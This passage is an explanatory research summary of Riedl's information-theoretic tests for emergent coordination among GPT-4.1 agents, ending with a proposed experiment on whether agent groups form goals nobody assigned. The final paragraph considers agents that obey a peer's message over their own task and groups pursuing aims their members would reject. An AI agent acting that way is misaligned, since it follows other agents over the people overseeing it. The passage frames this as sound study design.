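Another approach is to ask whether the group behaves as a unit, without first naming a goal for each agent. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for information about a group's future that is present in the whole but not in any one member. One of the tests calculates

*S* = I(*V<sub>t</sub>*; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> I(*X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

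Here *X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> is what agent *k* does at time *t*, and *V<sub>t</sub>* describes the group as a whole. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means the group's present state predicts its future better than the sum of the members' separate contributions.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants each enter 11:00 or 13:00 every day, with equal probability, and *V* records whether their entries match. If tomorrow's *V* always equals today's, then today's *V* gives one bit of information about tomorrow's. Neither assistant's entry today gives any information about tomorrow's *V* on its own, so *S* = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

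If the assistants always enter the same slot as each other and keep it from one day to the next, and *V* records that slot, then each entry alone predicts tomorrow's slot perfectly, so *S* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The assistants are perfectly coordinated but get a negative score because the test subtracts the same information twice. Riedl therefore adds two tests. One checks whether two agents' present choices together predict their next choices in a way that neither does alone. The other measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's future, and whether this is more than the best pair among them reveals.

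Agents can also look coordinated by accident. Riedl checks for this by comparing the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One mixes up which agent made which choice, and the other shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another. If the pattern depends on stable roles or on agents responding to each other at the right moment, shuffling should weaken it. But this doesn't rule out a common cause. If news makes every agent change direction at once, shifting their records will break up that pattern too, even if the agents never influenced one another.

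In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to take on different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with a plain prompt, 200 with a personality for each agent, and 200 with personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

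In all three versions, the members together provided some information that they did not provide separately. But groups of three reliably predicted the group's next error only with the added instruction. Even then, three agents provided almost no more information than the best pair, which suggests that they had mostly adjusted to the shared feedback rather than formed more complicated arrangements. The agents also took on more distinct roles. The prompts did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded, though groups did better when their members both shared some information and complemented one another.

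The method is better at finding a tendency across many groups than at judging a single group. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the test based on *S* at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined result was highly significant. Riedl also notes that the experiments used only one task, that the tests miss some patterns among larger numbers of agents, and that such information is hard to estimate from short records.

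Coordination also isn't strong evidence that a group has a goal. Riedl points out that similar patterns occur in simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion, and don't imply sophisticated thought. The agents in the experiment were all assigned the same goal, so the results show how a group can become better organised around a goal, not how it gets one that nobody assigned.

A more direct test would intervene on the agents, which is possible in the simulations Rajcic and Søgaard propose for studying goals. Researchers could give each agent in a group its own harmless task, make some of the tasks impossible and provide a message board. They could then tell one agent that it has already passed. If it was serving only its own task, it should stop. If it treats messages as instructions, it should carry on when a peer tells it to, even if the work no longer helps anybody. To look for a group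 goal, the researchers could remove an agent that does an essential part of the work and see whether others take it over without being assigned to. Some might do so only because they want to help, so the researchers would also have to check whether the group keeps pursuing anything that its members would reject when tested alone. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that such simulations are informative only if they resemble how people actually use agents, which keeps changing.
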